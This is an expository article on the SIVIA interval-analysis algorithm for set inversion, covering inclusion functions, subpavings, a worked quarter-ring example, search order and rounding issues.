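# Set inversion via interval analysis: bracketing the inputs that satisfy an output constraint with boxes

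## Intervals, boxes and pavings

Set inversion is the problem of finding all the inputs of a function whose outputs fall in a required set. For example, an engineer with a formula for a machine's behaviour solves a set inversion problem when working out which design parameters give acceptable behaviour. The answer is usually a region rather than a single point, and it may be curved, hollow or in several pieces. In 1993 Luc Jaulin and Eric Walter, two control researchers in France, published an algorithm for the problem called SIVIA (Set Inverter Via Interval Analysis). It describes the region with boxes that provably lie inside it, boxes that provably lie outside it, and a layer of boxes in between for which it could prove neither. Engineers have since applied SIVIA to parameter estimation, robotics and control, and researchers who verify neural networks now work on the same problem for a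 network's inputs.

Let f be a function from Rⁿ to Rᵐ and let Y be a set of outputs. The preimage of Y is the set X = {x : f(x) ∈ Y}, also written f⁻¹(Y) even if f has no inverse. *Interval Robotics*, a course text (Jaulin, 2012), gives the example f(x) = x² and Y = [4, 9], for which the preimage is [−3, −2] ∪ [2, 3]. In practice, one looks for X within a search box, which is a product of intervals, one per variable. This box may be very large.

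Many familiar problems take this form. For example, to find the points with x₁² + x₂² between 1 and 2 and x₁ + sin x₂ between 0 and 1, let f have those two expressions as its components and let Y be the box [1, 2] × [0, 1]. Solving an equation is the case where Y is a single point.

### Why testing points proves nothing

Jaulin and Walter (1993) argue in *Guaranteed Nonlinear Parameter Estimation via Interval Computations* that even an intensive search of X, testing inputs at random or on a regular grid, permits no definite conclusion, because it may always miss a very small part of the space. If the acceptable inputs in [0, 1] are exactly those between 0.3336 and 0.3338, for example, a grid with step 0.001 misses all of them, despite having 1,001 points. A fine enough grid would find them but could still miss a narrower set. It is just as serious a problem that a requirement satisfied at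 every grid point may fail between two of them.

If f is known to change no faster than a certain rate (a Lipschitz constant), its value at one point limits its values nearby, which can close the gaps. But the proof then depends on that constant, which somebody has to supply. Kearfott (1998) notes in *Interval Arithmetic Basics* that interval computations can take the place of Lipschitz constants, and that the resulting bounds are often sharper and easier to derive.

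### Interval arithmetic and inclusion functions

Interval arithmetic is ordinary arithmetic with intervals in place of numbers. The result of an operation on two intervals is the smallest interval that contains every result of the operation on a number from the first and a number from the second. Because the basic operations are so regular, the endpoints suffice to compute it:

- [a, b] + [c, d] runs from a + c to b + d
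- [a, b] − [c, d] runs from a − d, the smallest possible difference, to b − c, the largest
- [a, b] × [c, d] runs from the smallest to the largest of ac, ad, bc and bd
- [a, b]² runs from the smaller to the larger of a² and b², except that it starts at 0 if [a, b] contains 0

In interval arithmetic, [−1, 3] + [2, 5] = [1, 8] and [−1, 3] × [2, 5] = [−5, 15]. Division by an interval that does not contain 0 is multiplication by the interval of reciprocals. An increasing function such as the exponential is applied to each endpoint.

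*Computer-Assisted Proofs* (2025), a set of lecture slides from ENS Lyon, traces the history of intervals from Archimedes, who enclosed π between 223/71 and 22/7, through Rosalind Cecil Young's 1931 Cambridge thesis to Ramon Moore's 1962 thesis and 1966 book. Their first purpose was to keep track of rounding errors, which still matters for computer-assisted proofs. If a computer rounds every lower endpoint down and every upper endpoint up, the resulting interval is slightly too wide but certain to contain the exact one.

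With several variables the intervals become boxes. A box is a product of intervals, [x] = [x₁] × … × [xₙ], and its width w([x]) is the length of its longest side. Thus [1, 2] × [−1, 3] has width 4. An inclusion function for f is a rule F that takes a box and returns a box, and in the definition of Jaulin and Walter it has to meet two conditions:

1. F([x]) contains f(x) for every x in [x].
2. As the width of [x] shrinks to zero, so does the width of F([x]).

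Every proof in the method depends only on the first condition. The second is meant to ensure that answers become sharp as boxes shrink, and Jaulin and Walter allow some slack in it for rounding. Jaulin later made it a separate property, which he calls convergence.

The easiest inclusion function to build is the natural one, which replaces each variable in the formula for f with its interval and each operation with its interval version. This also works for a computer program with a loop. The natural inclusion function converges if all the operations are continuous. Jaulin shows that it can fail to converge otherwise, using the formula 1/(1/x), which equals x away from zero. On [−a, a], both divisions give [−∞, ∞], so the enclosure is correct but useless however small a is.

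### Overestimation, and what splitting does about it

Even a convergent inclusion function can return an interval much wider than the true range. For example, the range of x² − x on [0, 1] is [−1/4, 0], with the minimum at x = 1/2. Evaluating the formula term by term gives [0, 1]² − [0, 1] = [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1], which is eight times as wide. The lower end, −1, would require x² = 0 and x = 1 at once. Interval subtraction allows for such pairings because it treats the two terms as independent, even though they share a variable. For the same reason, [1, 3] − [1, 3] is [−2, 2] rather than zero.

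One remedy is to cut the interval and evaluate the pieces separately. On [0, 1/2] the formula gives [0, 1/4] − [0, 1/2] = [−1/2, 1/4], and on [1/2, 1] it gives [1/4, 1] − [1/2, 1] = [−3/4, 1/2]. The halves together give [−3/4, 1/2], and quarters give [−1/2, 1/4]. In general, an even number of equal pieces of width h gives [−1/4 − h, h]. The error at each end is h, so a thousand pieces give [−0.251, 0.001]. *Interval dependency*, a documentation page for the Python package pyuncertainnumber, shows the same effect in software, where 5,000 subintervals give [0, 0.2501] for a range that should end at 0.25. In *(Extended) Interval Analysis*, Brucker and Stell (2025) prove that splitting converges for a broad class of functions, provided that the interval function is Lipschitz-continuous and that shrinking an input interval never produces an output outside the original output. They checked the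 proof with the proof assistant Isabelle.

The other remedy is to change the formula. Expressions that are equal for numbers need not be equal for intervals, as the ENS Lyon slides show for x² − x + 1 on [−2, 1]:

| Form evaluated | Enclosure |
|---|---|
| x² − x + 1 | [0, 7] |
| x(x − 1) + 1 | [−2, 7] |
| (x − 1/2)² + 3/4 | [3/4, 7], the exact range |
| first-order Taylor form about the midpoint | [−5.75, 9.25] |
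| second-order Taylor form about the midpoint | [−1.25, 7] |

The first-order form uses the mean value theorem to enclose f([x]) in f(m) + f′([x]) × ([x] − m), where m is the midpoint of [x]. It gives the widest enclosure in this example, but it does better on narrow intervals because its error shrinks with the square of the width, while the error of the natural form shrinks only in proportion to the width.

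The forms can be used together, since the true range lies in every enclosure and hence in their intersection. Kearfott does this for x² − x on [0, 1], where the range is [−1/4, 0]. The factored form x(x − 1) gives [−1, 0] and the mean value form gives [−3/4, 1/4]. Their intersection, [−3/4, 0], is sharper than either.

The completed square is exact because x occurs in it only once. Kosheleva, Kreinovich and Sriboonchitta, in *Simplest Polynomial for Which Naive (Straightforward) Interval Computations Cannot Be Exact*, note that this holds for any expression in which each variable occurs once, and that every quadratic in one variable can be written this way by completing the square. They also prove that no rearrangement of x₁³ − x₁x₂ gives the exact range on every box. Interval arithmetic always produces endpoints that are piecewise rational functions of the input endpoints (ratios of polynomials,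 perhaps different ones in different regions). For x₁ in [0, 1] and x₂ fixed between 1 and 3, the true minimum is −(2/3)·x₂·√x₂/√3, which is not piecewise rational because of the square root.

Calculus gives that particular range easily. For polynomials in many variables, however, A. A. Gaganov proved in 1982 that bounding the range over a box is NP-hard, meaning that the running time of every known method can grow extremely fast with the number of variables. The proof, which the ENS Lyon slides reproduce, turns a logical formula into a polynomial on the box [0, 1]ⁿ. The polynomial reaches 1 if some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula, and otherwise never exceeds 7/8. Anyone who could always compute its maximum to within less than 1/16 could therefore decide whether such formulas have a solution. Inclusion functions that are quick to evaluate therefore overestimate some ranges.

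### Inner, outer and boundary boxes

An inclusion function replaces a test of infinitely many points with a comparison of two sets, F([x]) and Y. If F([x]) lies inside Y, every point of [x] satisfies the requirement, and [x] is an inner box. If F([x]) and Y are disjoint, no point of [x] satisfies it, and [x] is an outer box. Otherwise, the box is undecided.

For the ring of points with x₁² + x₂² between 4 and 9, the box [−1, 1] × [2, 2.2] gives [0, 1] + [4, 4.84] = [4, 5.84], which lies inside [4, 9], so this is an inner box. The box [−2, 1] × [4, 5] gives [16, 29], which lies entirely outside [4, 9], so it is an outer box. The box [1, 2] × [1, 2] gives [2, 8], which lies only partly inside [4, 9], so it is undecided. SIVIA cuts an undecided box in two and tests each part, repeating this until the width reaches a tolerance ε, when it classifies any box still undecided as a boundary box.

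A finite union of boxes that overlap at most on their edges is a subpaving. When such boxes fill the whole search box they form a paving of it, and here each of them is an inner, an outer or a boundary box. The union of the inner boxes is the inner approximation of X. The union of the inner and the boundary boxes is the outer approximation. Within the search box,

inner approximation ⊆ X ⊆ outer approximation.

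Outer boxes cover the part of the search box outside the outer approximation, so they do not belong to it, despite the similar names.

Even a crude bracket is useful. An exercise in Jaulin's slides for *Interval Robotics* asks for an inner and an outer subpaving of the disc of radius 2, each made of a single box. The square [−√2, √2]² fits inside the disc, and the square [−2, 2]² contains it. Their areas are 8 and 16, while the disc's is about 12.6, and using more boxes narrows the gap.

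### Boxes, ellipsoids and polytopes

Shapes other than boxes can also enclose a solution set. When f is linear and Y is a box, X is a convex polyhedron. One can describe it exactly by its corners if it is bounded, or enclose it more simply in an ellipsoid or a parallelotope (a slanted box). Jaulin and Walter observe that most work on estimation with bounded errors had dealt with this linear case, and that very few guaranteed methods existed outside it. Several years later Jaulin, Kieffer and colleagues, in *Guaranteed nonlinear estimation using constraint propagation on sets*, still described the nonlinear case as much less developed.

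A single convex shape that contains a set must also cover whatever lies between the set's parts. Any interval that contains [−3, −2] ∪ [2, 3] also contains the gap, and is at least three times as long as the set. The smallest convex region around the ring above is the full disc of radius 3, and the hole makes up four ninths of that disc. A single box around the ring also covers the hole. Jaulin, Kieffer and colleagues give this as their reason for moving from boxes to subpavings in their textbook *Applied Interval Analysis* (2001).

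A union of boxes can have holes or consist of separate pieces, and nobody has to know in advance how many pieces there are. Kieffer, Jaulin and colleagues (2000) state in *Guaranteed set computation with subpavings* that subpavings can, at least in principle, approximate any compact (closed and bounded) set as accurately as desired. They measure accuracy by the Hausdorff distance, the greatest distance from a point of either set to the nearest point of the other.

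For linear problems, though, where X is a polytope, the older shapes remain better than boxes. One linear inequality describes a slanted edge exactly, whereas a subpaving approximates it with a staircase of boxes. Covering the diagonal of a unit square with boxes of width ε takes about 1/ε of them, and the count grows much faster in higher dimensions.

### An undecided box need not touch the edge of X

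The undecided boxes, also called boundary boxes, cover every point on the edge of X that lies in the interior of the search box, but they can also contain points that are not on the edge. They cover each such edge point because it has both points of X and points outside X arbitrarily close to it. Since the paving has finitely many boxes, at least one box that contains the edge point also contains points of the opposite kind, which are outside X if the edge point is in X and in X otherwise. That box can be neither inner nor outer, so it is undecided. Another exercise in Jaulin's slides asks whether the edge contains all the undecided boxes, and the answer is that the undecided boxes contain the edge.

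Overestimation is the usual reason. Let Y = [−1/2, 1/2] and consider x² − x on [0, 1] again. Every value lies between −1/4 and 0, so the whole interval belongs to X, which extends from about x = −0.37 to x = 1.37. But the natural inclusion function returns [−1, 1], which leaves the interval undecided. After one bisection, the left half is accepted because its enclosure, [−1/2, 1/4], fits inside Y. The right half has to be bisected again before the enclosures of both its parts fit. With a tolerance of 1/2, the right half would have stayed in the paving as a boundary box, even though it is well inside X.

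A box can also be undecided when no variable recurs within a component. Let f(x) = (x, x) on [0, 1], with Y = [0, 0.3] × [0.7, 1]. The outputs form a diagonal line that misses Y, so X is empty and has no edge. But the smallest box around the diagonal is the unit square, which meets Y, so [0, 1] is undecided. This is a simple case of the wrapping effect, the overestimation caused by enclosing a set that is not a box in an axis-aligned box. The two halves of [0, 1] give the squares [0, 0.5]² and [0.5, 1]², neither of which meets Y, so both halves become outer boxes.

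How conditions are combined can have the same result. Jaulin considers the requirement "x ≤ 7 or x ≥ 6", which every real number meets. On [5, 8], each condition is true for some points and false for others, so both are undecided, and combining them with "or" also gives undecided.

In each of these examples, a little splitting resolves the uncertainty. A boundary box is therefore one that was still undecided when the computation stopped. It may straddle the edge of X, or it may lie entirely inside or outside X and need only a smaller tolerance or a better inclusion function to be classified.

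### Storing a subpaving as a binary tree

A paving may contain many boxes, and a plain list of them is awkward to use. For example, a new box may lie inside a subpaving because several of the listed boxes together cover it, even though no single one contains it. Checking the new box against each entry in turn is therefore not enough.

Kieffer and colleagues avoid this by restricting which boxes may occur. Every box must come from one root box by repeatedly cutting the longest side at its midpoint. If several sides are equally long, the one with the lowest index is cut. A subpaving made only of such boxes is called regular. Any two boxes that can be produced this way are either nested or overlap at most along an edge, which makes regular subpavings easy to work with. The scheme works in any dimension and generalizes the quadtrees and octrees used in computer graphics to store pictures and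 solids.

The history of cuts forms a binary tree, in which each node is a box and its two branches, L and R, lead to its lower and upper halves. In the example of Kieffer and colleagues, the root is [0, 4] × [0, 4]. The first cut produces L = [0, 2] × [0, 4] and R = [2, 4] × [0, 4]. The second side of R is longer than the first, so the next cut divides R into [2, 4] × [0, 2] and [2, 4] × [2, 4], and a third cut produces [2, 3] × [0, 2]. The tree omits any branch that leads to no box of the subpaving. The leaves, the nodes with no further branches, are the boxes of the subpaving.

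Different trees can describe the same region, because a box covers the same region as its two halves together. Merging siblings removes this redundancy. If both halves of a box are fully included, a single leaf for the whole box replaces them; if both are empty, the node is removed; otherwise, the two subtrees are joined under a common parent. A tree is minimal if no two of its leaves are siblings.

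Union and intersection are recursive procedures on two trees with the same root. At each node, if either tree is empty, the union is the other tree, and if either is the full box, the union is the full box. Otherwise the procedure handles the left and right branches separately and reunites the results. Intersection uses the same recursion, but an empty tree makes the result empty and a full box makes it the other tree. The recursion goes deeper only where both trees are partly filled, so a large uniform region takes a single step.

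Let A consist of [0, 2] × [0, 4] and [2, 3] × [0, 2], and let B consist of [3, 4] × [0, 2] and [2, 4] × [2, 4]. On the left branch, A is full and B is empty, so the union is immediately full. On the right branch, the procedure merges the two small boxes, which are siblings, into [2, 4] × [0, 2], then merges that with [2, 4] × [2, 4]. Finally, it merges the right half with the left, reducing the four boxes to one, the root. The intersection of A and B is empty, although the closed boxes share some edges, because the procedure disregards contacts of zero width.

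The remaining operation tests whether a box [z] lies in a subpaving and returns one of three results: 1 if [z] is inside, 0 if the two are disjoint, and the Boolean interval [0, 1], the set of both truth values, if [z] is partly in and partly out. At each node, the test cuts [z] along the line that divides the node's box and passes each piece down its own branch, until the piece reaches a full leaf or an empty branch. With A as above, the box [z] = [1, 2.5] × [0, 1] splits at x₁ = 2. Its left piece lies in the first box of A and its right piece in the second, so the result is 1, even though neither box contains all of [z].

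Kieffer and colleagues combine the results for the pieces with an interval version of the logical AND, and give an empty piece the value 1. Under the ordinary AND, a box with one piece inside the subpaving and one outside would score 0, as if it were disjoint from the subpaving, and a set inversion algorithm would then discard inputs that satisfy the requirement. The three results they describe require a mixed pair to give [0, 1] and empty pieces to be ignored. With this rule, Y itself can be a subpaving, with a hole or in several parts. One applies the test to the box F([x]) in the output space, and the three results correspond to an inner, an outer and an undecided box [x].

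## The SIVIA algorithm step by step

To run SIVIA one needs an inclusion function F for f and a way to compare the box F([x]) with Y.

### Origin

According to Jaulin, Kieffer and colleagues (2001) in *Applied Interval Analysis*, the work began in 1991, when Jaulin was preparing his doctoral thesis under Walter's supervision. The original problem was parameter estimation with bounded errors, which means finding every parameter value for which a model's output stays within known distances of the measurements. Jaulin and Walter (1993), in *Set Inversion via Interval-Analysis for Nonlinear Bounded-Error Estimation*, treated this as set inversion, gave the algorithm and proved that it converges. They tried it on two test cases and compared the results with those of signomial analysis, an existing guaranteed method. In a companion paper, *Guaranteed nonlinear parameter estimation from bounded-error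 data via interval analysis* (1993), they computed guaranteed estimates of the volume of the solution set and of the smallest box around it. A third paper that year, in the journal *Interval Computations*, summarised the results for specialists in interval methods.

Jaulin and Walter cite Ramon Moore's 1992 article *Parameter sets for bounded-error data* as an independent proposal to use interval analysis for this problem.

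Other researchers also cut regions into boxes and tested each one. Jaulin and Walter mention Kiendl and coworkers, who proved the stability of a control system box by box with a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that decreases over time. Hager (1993), in *Solving Large Systems of Nonlinear Constraints with Application to Data Modeling*, defined an abstract class of interval bisection algorithms for making decisions from observed data and showed that they are correct and terminate. A later paper, *Interval Constraint Solving for Camera Control and Motion Planning*, presents the general procedure of alternating a test with a cut and treats SIVIA as one instance. Kutsia and Schicho published another instance in 1999, whose test uses arbitrary-precision floating-point numbers.

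### The loop

The inputs are the search box, the inclusion function F, the set Y and the tolerance ε. The algorithm keeps a list of inner boxes, a list of boundary boxes, and a stack of boxes that still await a test. A stack is a pile from which one always takes the box added last. All three are empty at first, and the current box [x] is the search box. In the 1993 version of Jaulin and Walter the loop has four steps:

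1. If F([x]) ⊆ Y, add [x] to the inner boxes and go to step 4.
2. If F([x]) ∩ Y = ∅, discard [x] as an outer box and go to step 4.
3. If w([x]) ≤ ε, add [x] to the boundary boxes. Otherwise, bisect [x] and put both halves on the stack.
4. If the stack is empty, stop. Otherwise, take the top box off the stack, make it the current box [x] and go to step 1.

Bisection again cuts the longest side at its midpoint, so [1, 2] × [−1, 3] splits into [1, 2] × [−1, 1] and [1, 2] × [1, 3].

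The width test comes after both proofs, so the algorithm tries to classify even a very small box before making it a boundary box. Step 2 does not store the outer boxes, since the other two lists are enough to bracket X. A user who wants the complete paving has to keep them, as Jaulin does in his 2012 course, where the program draws inner boxes in red, outer boxes in blue and boundary boxes in yellow. That version also stops cutting only when the width is strictly less than ε. For example, if the search box is [0, 4] × [0, 4] and ε = 1, the 1993 version stops at squares of side 1, while the 2012 version continues to squares of side 0.5.

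### Why the two tests are sound

Both proofs use the first condition on an inclusion function, that f(x) lies in F([x]) for every x in [x].

- If F([x]) ⊆ Y, then every x in [x] has f(x) ∈ F([x]) ⊆ Y, so x ∈ X.
- If F([x]) ∩ Y = ∅, then every x in [x] has f(x) ∈ F([x]), so f(x) ∉ Y and x ∉ X.

The bracket follows because bisection loses no points. Every point of the search box is always in an inner box, an outer box, a boundary box or a box that has yet to be tested. When the stack is empty, no untested boxes remain. Outer boxes contain no points of X, so every point of X must then be in an inner or a boundary box.

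The loop also always ends, because in n dimensions, n successive cuts of the longest side at least halve the width of a box. After finitely many cuts, every remaining piece has width ε or less. The next section covers how quickly the bracket tightens and how many boxes this takes.

The proofs assume that f has a value at every point of the box, an assumption that is easy to overlook when writing a program. In Jaulin's course, the square root of the interval [−10, 4] is [0, 2] because the operation ignores negative numbers. If f(x) = √x and Y = [0, 3], step 1 would accept [−10, 4] as an inner box, although −5 has no real square root. The user can prevent this by adding the condition x ≥ 0 as a further component of f.

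Nothing in steps 3 and 4 depends on how the two tests work, so others can take their place if they are sound. Goubault, Herath Mudiyanselage and Putot (2026), in *Solving quantified constraint satisfaction problems with applications to control*, keep the loop but replace the tests with two "oracles", one that can prove that a box lies in the solution set and one that can prove that it lies outside. This lets them handle requirements with "for all" and "there exists". In their running example, they look for every x such that

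p² − (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) ∈ [−1/4, 1/4] for all p in [0, 1/4].

Since p² takes every value from 0 to 1/16, the requirement holds for every p exactly when −(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) lies between −1/4 and 3/16. This happens on three separate intervals, around 1, 2 and 3. To accept a box of x-values, the first oracle must show that the requirement holds for every x in the box and every p. To reject it, the second only has to show that for each x in the box some p breaks the requirement. Goubault and colleagues point out that a local method would find only part of the solution set, within one of the three intervals. The loop brackets all three because it starts from the whole domain.

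### A quarter ring by hand

Let X be the part of the ring 4 ≤ x₁² + x₂² ≤ 9 in the search box [0, 4] × [0, 4]. Here f(x) = x₁² + x₂² and Y = [4, 9]. Each variable occurs once in f, so the natural inclusion function gives the exact range. For a box with lower left corner (a, b) and upper right corner (c, d), this range is [a² + b², c² + d²].

This example uses ε = 1 and cuts across x₁ first when the sides are equal. The search box has the enclosure [0, 32] and is undecided, as are its two halves, with enclosures [0, 20] and [4, 32]. Cutting the halves gives four squares of side 2, with enclosures [0, 8], [4, 20], [4, 20] and [8, 32], all undecided. Cutting these squares gives eight 1 by 2 rectangles, of which only [3, 4] × [2, 4] can be classified. Its enclosure is [13, 32], so it is an outer box. Cutting the other seven gives fourteen unit squares. The table lists the enclosure for every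 unit square in the search box, including the two in the rectangle SIVIA already rejected.

| | x₁ from 0 to 1 | x₁ from 1 to 2 | x₁ from 2 to 3 | x₁ from 3 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ from 3 to 4 | [9, 17] undecided | [10, 20] outer | [13, 25] outer | [18, 32] outer |
| x₂ from 2 to 3 | [4, 10] undecided | [5, 13] undecided | [8, 18] undecided | [13, 25] outer |
| x₂ from 1 to 2 | [1, 5] undecided | [2, 8] undecided | [5, 13] undecided | [10, 20] outer |
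| x₂ from 0 to 1 | [0, 2] outer | [1, 5] undecided | [4, 10] undecided | [9, 17] undecided |

There are no inner boxes and ten boundary boxes. The ring is 1 wide, and none of these squares fits inside it. At this tolerance, SIVIA has proved only that X lies within a region of area 10.

With ε = 0.5, the same run continues on the ten undecided squares, and boxes of all three kinds appear:

- [1.5, 2] × [1.5, 2] gives [4.5, 8], which lies inside [4, 9], so it is an inner box.
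- [0.5, 1] × [1, 1.5] gives [1.25, 3.25], which lies below 4, so it is an outer box.
- [1, 1.5] × [1, 1.5] gives [2, 4.5], which straddles 4, so it becomes a boundary box.

The inner boxes now have the same total area as seven squares of side 0.5, but there are only six of them, because SIVIA accepts the rectangle [2, 2.5] × [0, 1] whole, with the enclosure [4, 7.25]. It splits the mirror image, [0, 1] × [2, 2.5], into two squares because it first halves the x₁ interval of [0, 1] × [2, 3], so the paving is not symmetric even though the set is.

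Halving the tolerance once more gives the last row of the next table. The true area of the quarter ring is 5π/4, or about 3.927.

| ε | Boxes tested | Inner boxes | Boundary boxes | Outer boxes | Area of inner approximation | Area of outer approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 79 | 6 (equal to 7 squares of side 0.5) | 20 | 14 | 1.75 | 6.75 |
| 0.25 | 179 | 17 (equal to 42 squares of side 0.25) | 40 | 33 | 2.625 | 5.125 |

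The inner and outer areas approach the true area from below and above, and the gap between them falls from 10 to 5 to 2.5. A uniform grid would give the same areas, because a grid square inside a larger inner or outer box would get the same test result as that box. The grid needs 16, 64 and 256 tests at the three tolerances. SIVIA needs more tests than the grid at first, because it also tests the larger boxes, and fewer only once ε reaches 0.25. The saving then grows as ε shrinks, because SIVIA makes further cuts only near the two arcs.

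The square [3, 4] × [0, 1] has enclosure [9, 17], which meets Y only at 9, and the square touches X only at the corner (3, 0). It is neither an inner box nor an outer box, because that corner belongs to X and the rest of the square does not. Cutting the square settles most of its area. For example, [3.5, 4] × [0, 1] has enclosure [12.25, 17], so it is an outer box. But the piece containing (3, 0) remains undecided however small it becomes, and the same happens at (0, 3). If the requirement were the strict inequality x₁² + x₂² < 9, step 2 would discard the whole square at once.

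### Optimisation and root finding

Interval methods for finding minima and solving equations also bisect boxes and discard some of them. *An Interval Branch and Bound Algorithm for Bound Constrained Optimization Problems* (Kearfott, 1992) describes the usual scheme for minimizing a function over a box. The program computes a lower bound of the function on every box in its list, then bisects the box with the smallest lower bound. It also keeps an upper bound on the minimum, which it can get from any known value of the function, and discards every box whose lower bound exceeds this upper bound.

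SIVIA has to classify the whole search box, so unlike a minimisation program, it cannot discard one box because of a good value in another. Suppose a program had to minimise x₁² + x₂² on [0, 4] × [0, 4]. The value at (1, 1) is 2, so the minimum is at most 2. The first cut gives two halves with lower bounds 0 and 4, and the program discards the half with the bound 4. It then cuts the other half into two squares, again with lower bounds 0 and 4, and keeps only [0, 2] × [0, 2]. After two cuts, it has discarded most of the ring.

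Jaulin's course also applies SIVIA to an equation, the circle x₁² + x₂² − 1 = 0, with Y = {0}. Step 1 is then practically useless, because F([x]) fits inside {0} only if f is zero throughout the box. So the inner approximation is normally empty, and SIVIA returns a chain of boundary boxes that together contain all solutions, but it doesn't prove that any particular box contains one.

Programs for root finding supply that proof with an interval version of Newton's method. In one variable, with m the midpoint of [x] and F′ an inclusion function for the derivative, they compute

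N = m − f(m)/F′([x]).

Every root in [x] also lies in N. Kearfott states the theorem that, for any number of variables, [x] contains exactly one root if N lies in the interior of [x]. For f(x) = x² − 2 on [1, 2], the midpoint m is 1.5, f(m) is 0.25 and F′([x]) is [2, 4], so N = 1.5 − [0.0625, 0.125] = [1.375, 1.4375]. N lies in the interior of [1, 2], so a single step proves that [1, 2] contains exactly one root and encloses that root in N.

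SIVIA with ε = 1/16 arrives at the same interval. Four bisections of [1, 2] leave [1.375, 1.4375] as the only boundary box, with the enclosure [−0.11, 0.07] after rounding outwards. Noting that f changes sign between the endpoints would complete the proof here, but SIVIA doesn't check for this. A dedicated solver is better for finding a finite set of isolated roots. SIVIA is more useful when the solutions fill a region, because it can then find boxes that consist entirely of solutions.

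### The order of processing

The order in which SIVIA processes its boxes does not affect the final paving or the number of tests. The result for a box depends only on the box itself, F, Y and ε, and if the box has to be cut, the halves are the same whenever the cut is made. In global optimisation, the order does affect the amount of work, because the sooner the program finds a low value, the more boxes it can discard without cutting them.

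Jaulin and Walter used a stack in 1993, while Jaulin's course uses a queue, from which the program takes the oldest box first. A stack makes the search depth-first, so it follows one region down to the tolerance before returning to the others. A queue makes it breadth-first, so it processes all boxes of one size before any smaller ones. The recursive version by Kieffer and colleagues, which works on the binary tree of the previous section, is also depth-first if it finishes one branch before starting the other.

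The stack and the queue do differ in how much memory the waiting boxes need. In a depth-first search, each cut leaves one half waiting on the stack. In the ring example, eight cuts reduce the search box to a square of side 0.25, so the stack never holds more than nine boxes. The queue holds a whole generation of boxes at a time and grows to 60 in the same example.

The order affects the answer only if somebody stops the run early. The bracket is still valid then, provided that one adds the waiting boxes to the outer approximation, but it may be much looser in one order than in the other. Suppose that the run on the ring with ε = 0.25 stops after 14 bisections, and that the program then tests the waiting boxes without cutting them:

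- With a queue, the 14 bisections produce the unit squares of the first table. Ten of them are undecided, so the outer approximation has area 10.
- With a stack that always takes the lower half first, the program has finished the strip [0, 1] × [0, 2], where it has found five boundary boxes of side 0.25. Four boxes are still waiting, the largest of them half of the search box, and none of these can be classified. The outer approximation has area 14.3.

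The queue is clearly better here for an early bracket of the whole set, but someone who wants a few accurately located solutions may prefer the stack. Chenouard, Goldsztejn and Jermann (2009), in *Search Strategies for an Anytime Usage of the Branch and Prune Algorithm*, compared the two on the circle x² + y² = 1 in [−2, 2] × [−2, 2], with a tolerance of 0.01. Their algorithm is a relative of SIVIA that also shrinks each box with a contractor before cutting it. After 100 bisections, the depth-first search (the stack) had found 56 boxes of the final size, all on one part of the circle. The breadth-first search (the queue) had covered the circle evenly, but with boxes that were all still larger than the final size.

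They proposed a compromise. The program searches depth-first until it finds a box of the final size, then re-sorts the waiting boxes to put the one farthest from all the final-size boxes found so far first. On the circle, this produced only six small boxes in 100 bisections, but they were spread around it. Taking the farthest box at every step distributes the results slightly more evenly but is slow. On a flower-shaped region, that method took 27 seconds to find the first 200 boxes, while the compromise took 5. In a harder test, the solutions formed n separate balls of radius 1, placed at random in an n-dimensional box of side 200, and the program had to find at least one solution in each. Taking the farthest box at every step already failed at n = 3, whereas Chenouard and colleagues ran the compromise up to n = 14.

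Jermann, Revol and Solnon (2025) survey such strategies in *B&P algorithms for continuous constraint problems*. They write that breadth-first search gives more varied results, converges better and produces more useful output if interrupted, but that its drawback is memory use. They also mention a simpler mixture, which searches depth-first but takes a box in breadth-first order at regular intervals.

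## What SIVIA guarantees and what it costs

Jaulin and Walter make three claims when they call SIVIA's results guaranteed. Correctness means that every inner box lies in X and every outer box lies outside it. Termination means that the run ends. Convergence means that the inner and outer approximations both approach X as ε goes to zero. A run at a fixed ε relies on correctness and termination, which hold for any inclusion function, however crude. Convergence requires further conditions on both the inclusion function and the problem.

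### Correctness and termination

Correctness follows from f(x) ∈ F([x]) alone, as the previous section showed, so it does not depend on ε or on how tight F is. SIVIA would still be correct if F returned (−∞, ∞) for every box, but the whole search box would end up in boundary boxes.

The halving argument that showed why the run ends in the previous section also limits the number of tests. Let the search box be an n-dimensional cube of side w, and let k be the smallest whole number for which w/2ᵏ ≤ ε. After nk cuts, each side has been halved k times, so SIVIA cuts no further. The tested boxes therefore form a binary tree of depth at most nk, which has at most 2ⁿᵏ⁺¹ − 1 nodes, one for each test. In the quarter-ring example with ε = 1, both n and k are 2, so the limit is 31 tests, and SIVIA needed 29.

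*Thick set inversion* (Desrochers and Jaulin, 2017) gives a worst case of (w/ε)ⁿ iterations, which would be 16 here and occurs when every test fails. The formula counts only the smallest boxes, not the larger ones that SIVIA tests along the way, but the order of magnitude is right.

### Rounding

Both proofs assume exact arithmetic, so rounding to the nearest representable number can violate correctness. Let f(x) = x + 1, let Y = (−∞, 1], and let the search box be [−1, 10⁻¹⁷]. In standard double precision, the next number above 1 is about 1 + 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, so 1 + 10⁻¹⁷ rounds to 1. The computed enclosure is [0, 1], and SIVIA accepts the whole box, although every x above 0 violates the requirement. With outward rounding, the upper end becomes the next number above 1, so SIVIA correctly classifies the box as undecided.

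Outward rounding is easy for the basic operations but harder for other functions. *Interval Constraint Solving for Camera Control and Motion Planning* points out that the 1985 floating-point standard, IEEE 754, requires correct rounding only for addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square roots. An inclusion function that contains a sine or an exponential therefore needs a library that bounds the error in its results.

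Rounding can also prevent termination. Near 1000, neighbouring double-precision numbers are about 1.1 × 10⁻¹³ apart. If ε is 10⁻¹⁴, an interval between two neighbours is still wider than ε, but its midpoint rounds to one of its endpoints, so bisecting it produces the same interval again. If that interval is undecided, the loop never ends. To avoid this, a program can also stop at canonical boxes, in which the endpoints of every side are equal or neighbouring floating-point numbers.

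Convergence is only approximate on a computer because outward rounding keeps F([x]) from becoming arbitrarily narrow. For most formulas, this limit takes effect only at values of ε far smaller than a paving could reach in practice.

### When the bracket closes

This argument requires a convergent inclusion function, which means that the width of the enclosure goes to zero as the width of the box does. Only a continuous f can have one, because any two nearby points fit in a small box, and the values of f at both points lie in that box's small enclosure, so they must be close.

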